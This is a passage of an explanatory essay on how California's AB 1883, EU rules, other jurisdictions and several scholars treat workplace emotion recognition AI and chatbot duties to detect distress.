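An August version of the bill would have banned tools "capable of" recognising emotions, according to CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), which collects the bill's versions and official analyses. The final version bans only the use of a tool to recognise emotions. An employer can therefore keep a general-purpose chatbot that can label emotions in photographs, as long as nobody uses it to label the emotions of staff. The law places no duty on vendors, whereas the EU ban applies to both vendors and their customers.

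### Inferences from messages

The law's ban on inferring emotions is not limited to biometric data. The statute doesn't specify what the inference must be based on, and it includes "communications" among the things a surveillance tool can collect. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes the law more narrowly, as a ban on predicting workers' emotions from their biometric data.

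Under AB 1883, an employer probably can't run a sentiment classifier on a worker's meeting chat messages, such as "no problem", but the European Commission interprets the EU ban as allowing this.

Courts normally start from a law's wording, and this bill's wording is broad. Lawmakers also limited neural data by its source, excluding anything inferred from non-neural information, so they could have limited emotion inference in the same way. An employer could still argue that they had only biometric data in mind. The California Assembly's *AB 1883* (2026), an analysis of the May version, reports that the bill's author, Isaac Bryan, described emotion recognition as the use of biometric data such as facial expressions, heart rate or tone of voice.

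Some products for analysing messages may still be legal. The ban concerns "an individual's" emotional state, so a vendor might argue that it doesn't cover a weekly report on a department's average mood. That argument is weak if the software produces the average by scoring each person's messages. A vendor whose software rates messages as "toxic" has a better argument, because the software assesses the text rather than the writer's feelings.

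The law doesn't define "emotional state", and it has no exclusions like the EU's for obvious expressions and physical states. It is therefore unclear whether the law covers stress, boredom or a simple count of smiles.

### The safety exception

AB 1883 allows employers to use a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. Lawyers disagree about what this wording means.

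Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, treat safety as an exception that would let employers infer emotions to keep people safe. HR Dive also reports that the law permits safety uses. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg reads the clause more narrowly in *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance* (2026). It says employers may use surveillance tools for safety or other purposes as long as the tools don't infer emotions or collect neural data, which would mean the clause creates no exception to the ban.

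The bill's history supports the broader reading. The April and May versions let employers use surveillance tools for safety only if the tools did not include AI that inferred emotions, but lawmakers later removed that condition. The wording also supports this reading, since "otherwise" suggests that the requirement to stay outside the ban applies to purposes other than safety. If it applied to safety as well, mentioning safety would have been unnecessary.

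But the broader reading leaves a large gap. Unlike the EU's exception, as the Commission interprets it, California's isn't limited to protecting life and health, and the employer doesn't have to show that the monitoring is necessary. A shop could claim that it scans its staff for anger to prevent violence, and a court would have to decide whether that was the real reason. The shop's claim would be weaker if it then used the same readings in a performance review.

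California's law has no separate medical exception and does not make an employee's consent a defence. An optional stress plug-in like Myndoor's could therefore cause legal trouble for a California employer, although the employer might argue that the employees were using the tool themselves.

### Contractors, applicants and pupils

The bill originally protected independent contractors too, but the Senate limited it to employees, which leaves out many drivers and couriers who work through apps. The Senate also removed bans on analysing how workers walk, on inferring protected characteristics such as religion or disability, and on using facial recognition to make inferences for disciplinary purposes.

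AB 1883 doesn't mention job applicants. An applicant in California isn't yet an employee, so the law probably doesn't cover interview software that scores enthusiasm from a candidate's face. The European Commission includes applicants in the EU ban.

In schools, the law protects teachers and other staff, because a school district is an employer, but it doesn't address pupils. A California school that installed cameras like those in Hangzhou would break it if the software inferred the teacher's emotions, but not if it inferred only the pupils'.

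### Arguments for and against the bill

The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill. Its coalition argued that AI, unlike a human supervisor, can monitor workers continuously. It also warned that emotion recognition may misread cultural differences in expression and label some ways of speaking as aggressive.

Bryan's main example was software from Cogito, now part of Verint, which monitored call-centre staff for the insurers MetLife and Humana. The software showed tired agents an image of a coffee cup. According to Bryan, supervisors also received a report showing which agents had received the most prompts to change their tone.

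Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, wanted to keep tools that detect unsafe driving, identify theft, or flag inappropriate behaviour towards customers. Cities and counties feared that the bill would affect ordinary systems such as security cameras, key cards, Teams and Slack. They wrote that some of the technologies "conjure images from science fiction", but *AB 1883* (2026), an April analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, says that companies are already selling them.

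The final version resolves most of these objections. A key card doesn't infer anyone's emotions, and a tool that spots theft doesn't need to. A tool that detects unsafe driving may not need to either, and if it does, the safety exception probably covers it. Software that monitors how staff treat customers still poses a conflict, because an employer may want to know when an agent sounds angry. The software could instead check for insults or broken promises, and the agent could dispute those findings more easily.

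Lawmakers accepted the final version by 56 votes to eight. Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center called the wider package of worker protections a "breakthrough moment" (Merchant, 2026, *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*).

### Penalties and enforcement

An employer that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $500 for each violation. The statute has no rule for counting violations, so Barnes & Thornburg warns that the total could grow quickly. If a company illegally monitored 500 call-centre agents for 20 working days, the maximum penalty would be $250,000 at one violation per agent, or $5 million at one per agent per day.

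The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law and can ask a court for punitive damages or an order to stop the monitoring. The Senate removed a clause that would have let workers sue directly, and made enforcement by the Commissioner optional. Workers may still be able to sue for civil penalties, because California's Private Attorneys General Act lets employees do so under the state's Labor Code, which now includes AB 1883. AB 1883 also still names employees among those who may recover a penalty.

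Employees often will not know that software is scoring their emotions, so enforcement depends heavily on whether the Commissioner investigates. Legislative staff estimated that enforcement would cost about $2.5 million a year and noted that the work differs from the Commissioner's usual wage and retaliation cases.

Newsom also signed SB 947, which prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. It takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. The law could help an employee judged by a lawful but unreliable score, though the employer could still act if a person corroborated the result.

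### Illinois and other states

Tobey and colleagues note that other states have workplace surveillance laws, but that California's stands out for its specific references to emotion detection and neural data. A Massachusetts bill introduced in 2025 would also restrict emotion recognition in employee monitoring.

Illinois has the best-known US law on biometrics. Since 2008, its Biometric Information Privacy Act has required private organisations to get written consent before collecting fingerprints, voiceprints, or scans of someone's eyes, hands or face. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, which makes the law a serious threat to companies. But employers may make consent a condition of the job, so workers who object may have to find another job.

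The Act doesn't mention emotions, but it matters for emotion recognition because the software often maps the shape of a face before classifying the expression. Whether the map counts as a face scan may depend on whether it could identify the person. In 2024, a federal appeals court held that the Act doesn't cover data that can't identify anyone, which could exempt some emotion recognition tools.

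A separate Illinois law has covered AI analysis of video interviews since 2020. Employers must tell applicants that they use AI, explain how it works and what characteristics it evaluates, and get consent. Applicants can also have the video deleted. The law protects job applicants, whom AB 1883 probably leaves out, but it regulates the practice without banning it. An applicant who refuses has no right to an alternative interview, and the law specifies no penalty for employers who violate it.

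An Illinois law of August 2025 bars licensed therapists from letting AI detect a client's emotions or mental state. In 2026, California's legislature passed SB 903, a less strict bill with the same title as the Illinois law. Tobey and colleagues explain that it allows such uses if a licensed professional reviews and approves them.

### The United Kingdom and South Korea

In October 2022 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warned organisations against relying on emotion analysis. Its deputy commissioner, Stephen Bonner, said such technologies "may not work yet, or indeed ever". The ICO had not seen one that satisfied data protection law, and it was particularly worried about discrimination.

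Despite the warning, British employers and schools may use emotion recognition if they comply with data protection law, which requires a legal basis, fairness and transparency. In a strategy published in June 2025, the ICO promised to set a high bar for the lawful use of AI to infer emotions or intentions from people's bodies or behaviour. The strategy keeps the sceptical tone of 2022, but whether a use is lawful still depends on the individual case. A system's unreliability would count against it, as in the Budapest Bank case, which Hungary's authority decided under very similar rules.

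South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, doesn't ban emotion recognition either. It regulates "high-impact" AI, including systems for hiring, lending and evaluating school pupils. Providers must manage risks, arrange human supervision and tell users about the AI. Interview software that judges a candidate's enthusiasm, whether from their face or a transcript, would probably be high-impact because it affects hiring. Software that tracks the mood of existing staff is less clearly included. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised at least a year without fines while companies adapt.

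### Laws that require chatbots to notice distress

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for responding when a user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm, including a referral to a crisis service. From July 2027 they must also report each year how many referrals they made, without identifying users. A similar New York law requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect such messages.

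In practice, these laws require detection, because a chatbot can't respond to a suicidal message that it fails to recognise. But the duty depends on what the user expresses, so SB 243 doesn't require an operator to infer despair from short replies or a flat voice.

In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, which adds protections for children. Operators will have to assess risks to child users and undergo independent safety audits. Tobey and colleagues report that no other US law requires either for such products. SB 1119 also sets default limits on how long a child can chat. A child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

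China's proposal goes much further. In December 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. Providers would have to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. If a user explicitly mentioned suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. (These are the terms of the draft, and binding rules may differ.)

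The draft would also prohibit emotional manipulation and designs intended to make users dependent. Companion services could not obstruct a user who wanted to leave, which would rule out many of the replies to users' goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues recorded.

Assessing emotions also gives providers information they could use to keep lonely users talking. The draft partly addresses this by banning manipulation and restricting the use of conversations for training. Regulators would still need to check what providers did with each reading, not only whether the detector worked.

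### Whether detection duties conflict with the bans

A duty to detect distress and a ban on inferring emotions can usually coexist because they apply to different relationships. AB 1883 restricts what an employer may learn about its staff. SB 243 covers how a chatbot operator responds to a user who has chosen to talk to the chatbot. The operator gives the user a referral and does not report to an employer.

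The rules also differ in the kinds of signal they cover. Under EU law, a companion chatbot that recognises "I want to die" in a typed message isn't doing emotion recognition, because it uses no biometric data. A provider could meet California's duty by detecting such messages, and at least part of China's, as the Chinese draft doesn't specify whether providers should assess emotions from text, voices or faces.

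Conflicts are more likely when an employer or school supplies the chatbot. Suppose a Californian company gives its staff a companion chatbot for their wellbeing. SB 243 would require a response to suicidal messages, while AB 1883 would restrict the employer's use of AI to infer emotions. The safety exception would probably allow the detection on the broader reading. On the narrower one, the employer would have to argue that an explicit statement about suicide reveals an intention and not an emotional state, or that the operator was using the tool and the employer was not. Keeping individual results away from the employer would strengthen the last argument. (Ordinary office assistants avoid the problem, because SB 243 excludes chatbots meant only for a business's operations.)

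A voice companion that assessed every user's mood to satisfy a rule like China's would probably count as high-risk under EU law, and a school that required its pupils to use it could break the EU ban. The provider could offer a text-only version in the EU, though it would miss people who sound desperate but type nothing alarming.

The table compares the main rules. The rows for South Korea and the UK describe general laws that can apply to emotion recognition.

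| Place and rule | Signals covered | Settings | Exceptions or conditions | Maximum penalties | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: ban on inferring emotions | Biometric data, as the Commission reads it | Workplaces and education | Medical or safety reasons | €35 million or 7% of turnover | 2 February 2025 |
| California: AB 1883 | Any data from a surveillance tool, apparently including messages | Employees, public and private | Safety (scope disputed); some federal and defence work | $500 per violation | 1 January 2027 |
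| Illinois: biometric privacy | Fingerprints, voiceprints, scans of eyes, hands or faces | Most private organisations | Allowed with written consent | $5,000 in fixed damages, or actual losses if higher | 2008 |
| Illinois: video interviews | Interview recordings | Job applicants | Allowed with notice and consent | None specified | 2020 |
| UK: data protection law | Any personal data | Most organisations | Allowed with a legal basis and safeguards | £17.5 million or 4% of turnover | 2018 |
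| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Any | High-impact uses such as hiring | Allowed with risk management and notice | 30 million won | 22 January 2026 |
| China: duty to assess emotions | Not specified | Human-like AI services for the public | Intervention required in extreme cases | Warnings or suspension of the service | Draft of December 2025 |
| California: duty to respond to suicidal users | What users express | Companion chatbots | Customer service and business tools excluded | No cap; users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | 1 January 2026 |

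## Whether the bans rest on the right reasons

EU legislators gave two reasons for banning employers and schools from inferring emotions: the technology is unreliable, and the people it monitors are in a weak position to refuse. The unions behind California's AB 1883 made similar arguments. Both reasons support a ban on today's products, but if the products became much more accurate, only people's weak position to refuse would still support one.

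### How accuracy affects each argument

In the earlier example of a firm with 1,000 employees, 50 of them angry, the detector flags 40 of the angry employees and 95 others. The accuracy argument for a ban is that a manager may treat those 95 as hostile for no reason. This argument would not apply to a perfect detector, which would flag none of them.

The intrusion argument is about the 40 angry employees the detector correctly flags, who never chose to tell their manager that they were angry. A perfect detector would expose all 50 angry employees, and none of them could plausibly deny it. At present, an angry employee can blame the software, because about 70% of its flags are wrong.

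More accurate software doesn't make every intrusion worse. The service worker who got whispered prompts to smile had to act cheerful whether or not the software read her correctly. The production supervisor who often seems upset to others when she is happy might even benefit from greater accuracy.

In *Governing Mental-State Inference*, Horiuchi (2026) distinguishes the same two kinds of harm, calling them the "error pathway" and the "success pathway", and argues that each needs its own safeguards. Better testing doesn't make a secret reading acceptable, even if it is accurate, and strict privacy controls don't make a faulty clinical tool work.

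The EU ban applies however accurate emotion recognition becomes, but better accuracy could still weaken it through the safety exception. That exception covers only necessary monitoring, and it is hard to argue that an unreliable system is necessary. If the technology became reliable, the exception might cover more systems without any change in the law. Something similar could happen under the GDPR, because an organisation whose software works has a better case for using it than Budapest Bank had.

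### The surgeon and the perfect monitor

In *Emotional privacy*, a philosophy dissertation at Leiden University, Prégent (2026) sets the accuracy problem aside by imagining a system that reads everyone's emotions correctly, in any culture and in real time. In a proposition published with the dissertation, she argues that the ethical risks come mainly from the accuracy such systems may one day have, rather than from their current errors.

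One of her scenarios concerns Marie, a senior surgeon in a bitter custody dispute who arrives at work relieved to have something else to think about. The hospital's monitor displays "Not emotionally ready to proceed", temporarily blocks her from signing preoperative orders, and invites her to a wellbeing debrief. Nurses and doctors nearby look up in surprise. In the version on Universiteit Leiden's website, *What would happen to human interaction if AI could read our emotions?* (2026), Marie's employer takes her aside and stops her from operating.

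The reading is correct, because Marie is distressed. According to Prégent, she loses emotional privacy, the ability to manage how easily other people can read her feelings. She normally protects it by keeping the dispute to herself and showing the calm that people expect of a surgeon. Now her colleagues think the calm is fake, and she has to explain her divorce to keep working. Prégent proposes a moral right that a technology violates when it defeats this ability. A blush or an unusually perceptive friend doesn't violate the right, since people can still manage most of what they reveal.

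Even a perfect reading of Marie's distress wouldn't show that she would operate badly. To justify the monitoring as protecting patients, the hospital would need separate evidence that surgeons in her state make more mistakes. It could also look at her record. Prégent would accept checks if the hospital could show that safety depended on them, but she wants them to be confidential, for example with feedback that only the surgeon sees. This would remove much of the harm without making the reading any less accurate, so much of the harm depends on who receives the reading.

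Prégent also expects the objection that the monitor is no worse than a perceptive colleague. The philosopher Jesper Ryberg has made a similar argument about CCTV, that it affects privacy no differently than a person watching the street from a window does. Prégent replies that people's readings of one another are tentative. A colleague may think Marie looks tense, ask about it and change his mind, and she can deflect the question. The monitor's readings are continuous and one-sided. Prégent compares the shift from human to machine readings to the development of smartphones, which grew out of improved mobile phones but became a different kind of device.

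She admits it is hard to say when a technology crosses such a threshold, and assumes that perfect systems have crossed it by definition. The comparison therefore shows how the monitor could differ in kind from a colleague, but not that it does. Two of Ryberg's critics gave a simpler answer about state-run CCTV, which is that the difference lies in power. A colleague who guesses that Marie is upset can't lock her out of her work, but the hospital can.

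Unequal power can't explain all of Prégent's scenarios. In another, a minister apologises on television after a teenager is killed, and viewers point a phone app at her, which shows "remorse (10%)". Commentators discuss the score instead of her reasons. The viewers have no authority over the minister, and the AI Act exempts purely personal use. Prégent argues that a public apology can acknowledge a wrong and explain what will happen next even if the speaker doesn't feel remorse. Some voters would still reasonably want to know whether the minister meant it, but her feelings may be a poor guide to what her ministry does afterwards.

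Prégent criticises the AI Act for focusing on unreliability and giving no reason to restrict systems that work. This is too harsh on the workplace ban, because Recital 44 also mentions the imbalance of power. But it is a fair criticism of the ban's scope, which leaves out travellers at borders and suspects in police stations, even though they would find it at least as hard to refuse as employees would.

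Another scholar, Bouchagiar, would ban police from using AI to monitor emotions and courts from admitting the results as evidence, PYMNTS reports. He bases this on a proposed human right to "opacity", which would keep the state out of people's inner lives however accurate the technology became. One drawback is that a defendant might be unable to use an accurate reading that supported her account.

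### Whether a perfect reading is possible

Prégent's perfect system may be impossible, and not only for technical reasons. No measure of felt emotion is better than self-report, so nobody could confirm that a system was always right. Inoshita uses a related limit to defend "affective sovereignty", the norm that the person who has an emotion keeps the final say over what it means. Kim had earlier proposed the same norm, basing it on autonomy and dignity. Inoshita wants to show why a measuring system couldn't take over that authority, however much it improved.

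The argument starts from the range of labels a whole population would give a clip. Suppose 60% of people would call a face sad and 40% would call it tired. Three annotators would all agree 28% of the time, making the clip look unambiguous. On average, small panels understate how ambiguous clips are, because of a mathematical rule called Jensen's inequality. A larger panel would correct this, but people would still disagree about the face, so a system's confidence in one label doesn't establish what the face means.

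Inoshita then adds an openly moral premise, that nobody should treat a system's output as authoritative about something the system can't determine even in principle. The person concerned has the best access to the context that gives the emotion its meaning, so the authority belongs to them.

The argument's weak point is that annotators are observers, who may disagree about a worker's smile while the worker knows he is angry. Even when they disagree, a system with his heart rate, messages and earlier self-reports might still be able to predict what he would say he felt. Inoshita also accepts that a system may have limited authority where ambiguity is negligible, so the norm offers the least protection to people whose feelings are obvious.

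Affective sovereignty would let Marie reject the label "not emotionally ready", but by then her colleagues would have seen it. She objects to the hospital exposing her emotions, but the norm only determines who interprets them.

Prégent accepts that fully reliable systems may never exist, but she argues that her conclusions apply to any technology that makes emotions comparably easy to read, and perhaps to systems that only partly work. This seems right, because even an imperfect monitor can undermine Marie if her colleagues trust it more than they trust her. A wrong reading could then hurt her as much as a correct one, and she would also have to disprove it.

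### Doubting the science but keeping its words

The AI Act's wording may suggest that emotion recognition works better than it does. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, 2026) is mostly about psychological words such as "trust" and "learning" in rules for AI agents, but its main example is the Act. The paper points out that the legislators doubted the science but defined emotion recognition as identifying or inferring emotions. It argues that this wording assumes biometric signals correspond to inner states that a good enough system could detect.

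Lasser-Chere and colleagues argue that emotion recognition systems sort patterns in pixels and sound into categories that cultures have constructed. They would replace the term "emotion recognition" with "biometric pattern classification". They worry that the current term encourages companies to improve detection, when regulators should be asking whether inner states are the right thing to regulate.

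Legislators can regulate a product by its purpose without believing that it works, as they do with quack medicines. The proposed name would leave out that purpose and, read literally, would also cover software that unlocks a phone by recognising its owner's face. The criticism also does not account for the evidence from Cowen, Brooks and colleagues that faces carry some information about feelings.

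The critics have a stronger case against the rules for high-risk systems. Under those rules, a provider could report how often its system agrees with annotators' labels as if that were its accuracy at inferring emotions.

### One score, two sources

If intrusion is the better reason for a ban, the rule should depend on what an employer learns and can do with it. Horiuchi tests this with two imaginary cases in which an employer receives a score that classifies a job applicant as emotionally unstable. In one case the score comes from neural signals recorded by a wearable device, and in the other it comes from the applicant's writing and past online posts. The accuracy, the recipient, the hiring decision and the time the employer keeps the score are the same in both cases.

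The law may treat an instability score inferred from a job applicant's brain activity differently from the same score inferred from their writing, even when the employer is the same. The European Commission's guidelines count brain activity as biometric data, but not writing. Scoring applicants from brain activity could therefore break the EU ban if a court treated instability as an emotion rather than a personality trait. A California privacy law, SB 1223, gives neural data special protection but excludes information inferred from other sources.

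Language models can infer traits from writing, but not very accurately. Horiuchi cites a study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimated people's personality traits from their Facebook posts. The estimates correlated with their self-reports at 0.29 on average, which accounts for about 8% of the differences between people, but an employer might still use such a score.

The same test works for voice and chat logs. Suppose two employers want to know how their staff took the news about weekend shifts. One analyses voices in the meeting, and the other analyses the meeting chat. Both get a dashboard that rates a worker as "resentful, 70%", and both use it to decide on promotions. On the Commission's reading, only the employer that analysed voices has broken the ban. An employer that transcribed the meeting, deleted the audio and analysed the words would probably not break it either.

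The accuracy argument gives some support to this distinction between voice and text. In the monologues that El-Tawil and colleagues studied, the transcripts revealed a little about how pleasant the speakers felt, while the voices revealed almost nothing about their arousal. But text is also far from reliable. The intrusion argument weighs against the distinction, because a source that reveals more about people's feelings needs more protection.

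The distinction has better defences. People control their words more easily than their voices, and the worker who typed "no problem" decided what to reveal. Managers also read messages as part of their job, while few measure the pitch of an employee's voice. Both points are reasonable for a single message. They are less convincing when software searches two years of messages for changes in mood, because the worker never chose to reveal that pattern and no manager would have had time to look for it.

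Other laws partly close the gap, including the GDPR, Italian employment law and apparently AB 1883.

### Horiuchi's alternative

Horiuchi would replace the test of where a score comes from with a test of what it is for. A system would fall under his rules if it met three conditions:

- it produces a score, label, alert or similar output, or someone has configured it to do so;
- someone presents or uses the output as evidence of how a person thinks, feels, intends or is psychologically disposed; and
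- the output can be linked to an identifiable person.

Under Horiuchi's proposal, a vendor couldn't avoid the rules by calling its output "engagement" or "risk". The rules would apply even if the output were inaccurate, and being covered by them wouldn't make it valid evidence. The proposal builds on UNESCO's 2025 recommendation on neurotechnology, which calls for consistent ethical principles across neural and non-neural data but leaves the details to governments.

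Seven yes-or-no questions then determine how strict the rules are. The table shows the possible results.

| Result | When it applies | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Presumptive ban | Automated intervention without consent that can override someone's choices or treatment; or secret or coerced inference of a "core attribute" for a major decision or personalised manipulation | Allowed only under a narrow legal exception |
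| Tier 3 | Major decisions, such as hiring or credit; refusal would be very costly; or serious errors would be hard to reverse | Testing for the actual use, independent review and a way to challenge the result |
| Tier 2 | Continuous monitoring, invasive sensors, vulnerable people, or disclosure of a core attribute to others | Explicit permission, testing across groups and a way to pause |
| Tier 1 | Everything else, such as a mood diary that keeps its data on the user's phone | Notice, plain information about limits and easy deletion |

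Both versions of the instability score are in tier 3 because they affect hiring, but the source of the score can add further duties. An implant, for example, would have to meet requirements for bodily safety and removal that don't apply to an essay.

Horiuchi's scheme covers more than the EU ban but is more lenient. Its core attributes include mental health, intentions and political commitments, but not momentary reactions. Both the voice reading and the chat reading of the resentful worker would probably be in tier 3, so the employer could use them with safeguards, whereas the EU bans the voice reading outright. Horiuchi intends his rules as a minimum that leaves stricter laws in place, so the EU could add his protections for text and keep its ban.

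Marie could hardly refuse the monitor and keep her job, and its reading restricts her work. Whether the monitor is legal still depends on how the reading is defined. If it concerns her mental health, the monitor is presumptively illegal, but if it concerns a momentary reaction, tier 3 applies and the hospital may continue using it. Horiuchi acknowledges that his categories require judgement and that nobody has tested the thresholds.

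A rule this broad might also cover ordinary communication. Horiuchi excludes people's unaided impressions of one another, next-word prediction, and recommendations based only on what someone has chosen or done. General technical capability isn't enough for the rule to apply either. But an email assistant that tells its user "this customer sounds upset" could meet all three conditions. If every such remark required notice and documentation, companies might remove a harmless feature or show users so many notices that nobody reads them.

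Horiuchi also takes seriously the risk that legal recognition will make weak inferences look credible. A manager might assume that a score must mean something if the law has a tier for it. He replies that his rules impose a duty to justify a score or exclude it. Developers would have to record the task, the setting and how far people cooperated, so that a score from a clinic couldn't enter a hiring file unquestioned. This would help a court or a works council more than a busy manager, and a vendor could still advertise "tier 3 compliance" as proof that the product works.

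### What bans give up

Bans can also prevent helpful uses. *Constitutional Challenges in the Emotional AI Era* lists mental wellbeing, road safety and employee safety among employers' reasons for using the technology. Universiteit Leiden reports that Prégent herself thinks it could help detect neurological disorders early and help people who struggle to recognise emotions. In the dissertation she adds dementia care, where a system might detect pain or fear in residents who can no longer describe it.

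The EU ban still allows some of these uses, because drowsiness isn't an emotion under EU law and care-home residents aren't workers. Accessibility aids are more restricted. An employer in the EU may be able to give an autistic employee a certified medical device that interprets colleagues' expressions, but not a cheaper app without the certification. California's law has no medical exception. Legislators could allow such aids if only the employee sees the output and the employer can't store it.

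Bans also override the choices of workers who would welcome monitoring, such as someone who wants a warning when their stress is rising. The usual reply is that employees can't freely refuse their employer, as with the call-centre staff who signed consent forms to keep their jobs. Prégent adds that even free consent may not cover everything a monitor detects. Marie can agree to be monitored as a surgeon, but the monitor can't avoid also detecting what she feels as a parent going through a divorce.

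Prégent is more willing to accept consent at an airport, where travellers might agree to a brief emotional check in return for faster screening. Her reason is that security screening, unlike friendship or teamwork, doesn't depend on people exchanging emotional signals. But a traveller in the middle of a divorce would be just as exposed as Marie. The better reasons for treating the airport differently are that the check is short and that refusing it, if it has no other consequences, only means a longer wait.

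A third objection is that governments should regulate decisions, not inferences. A law could prohibit dismissing or rejecting someone because of an emotion reading, whatever its source, and allow everything else. Horiuchi considers this the most serious alternative to his own proposal and would prefer it wherever lawmakers can define the harmful act directly. Such a law would avoid disputes about what counts as biometric data and would still permit the mood diary and the email assistant.

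But some of the harm comes before any decision. The healthcare worker who felt forced to reveal her pregnancy had lost her privacy before she left her job. Scores can also pass from one department or company to another before anyone uses them. A rule about decisions is also hard to enforce, because a manager who has seen a reading can give another reason for passing someone over. An inspector can much more easily find out whether a company runs emotion recognition software than why it promoted one person over another.
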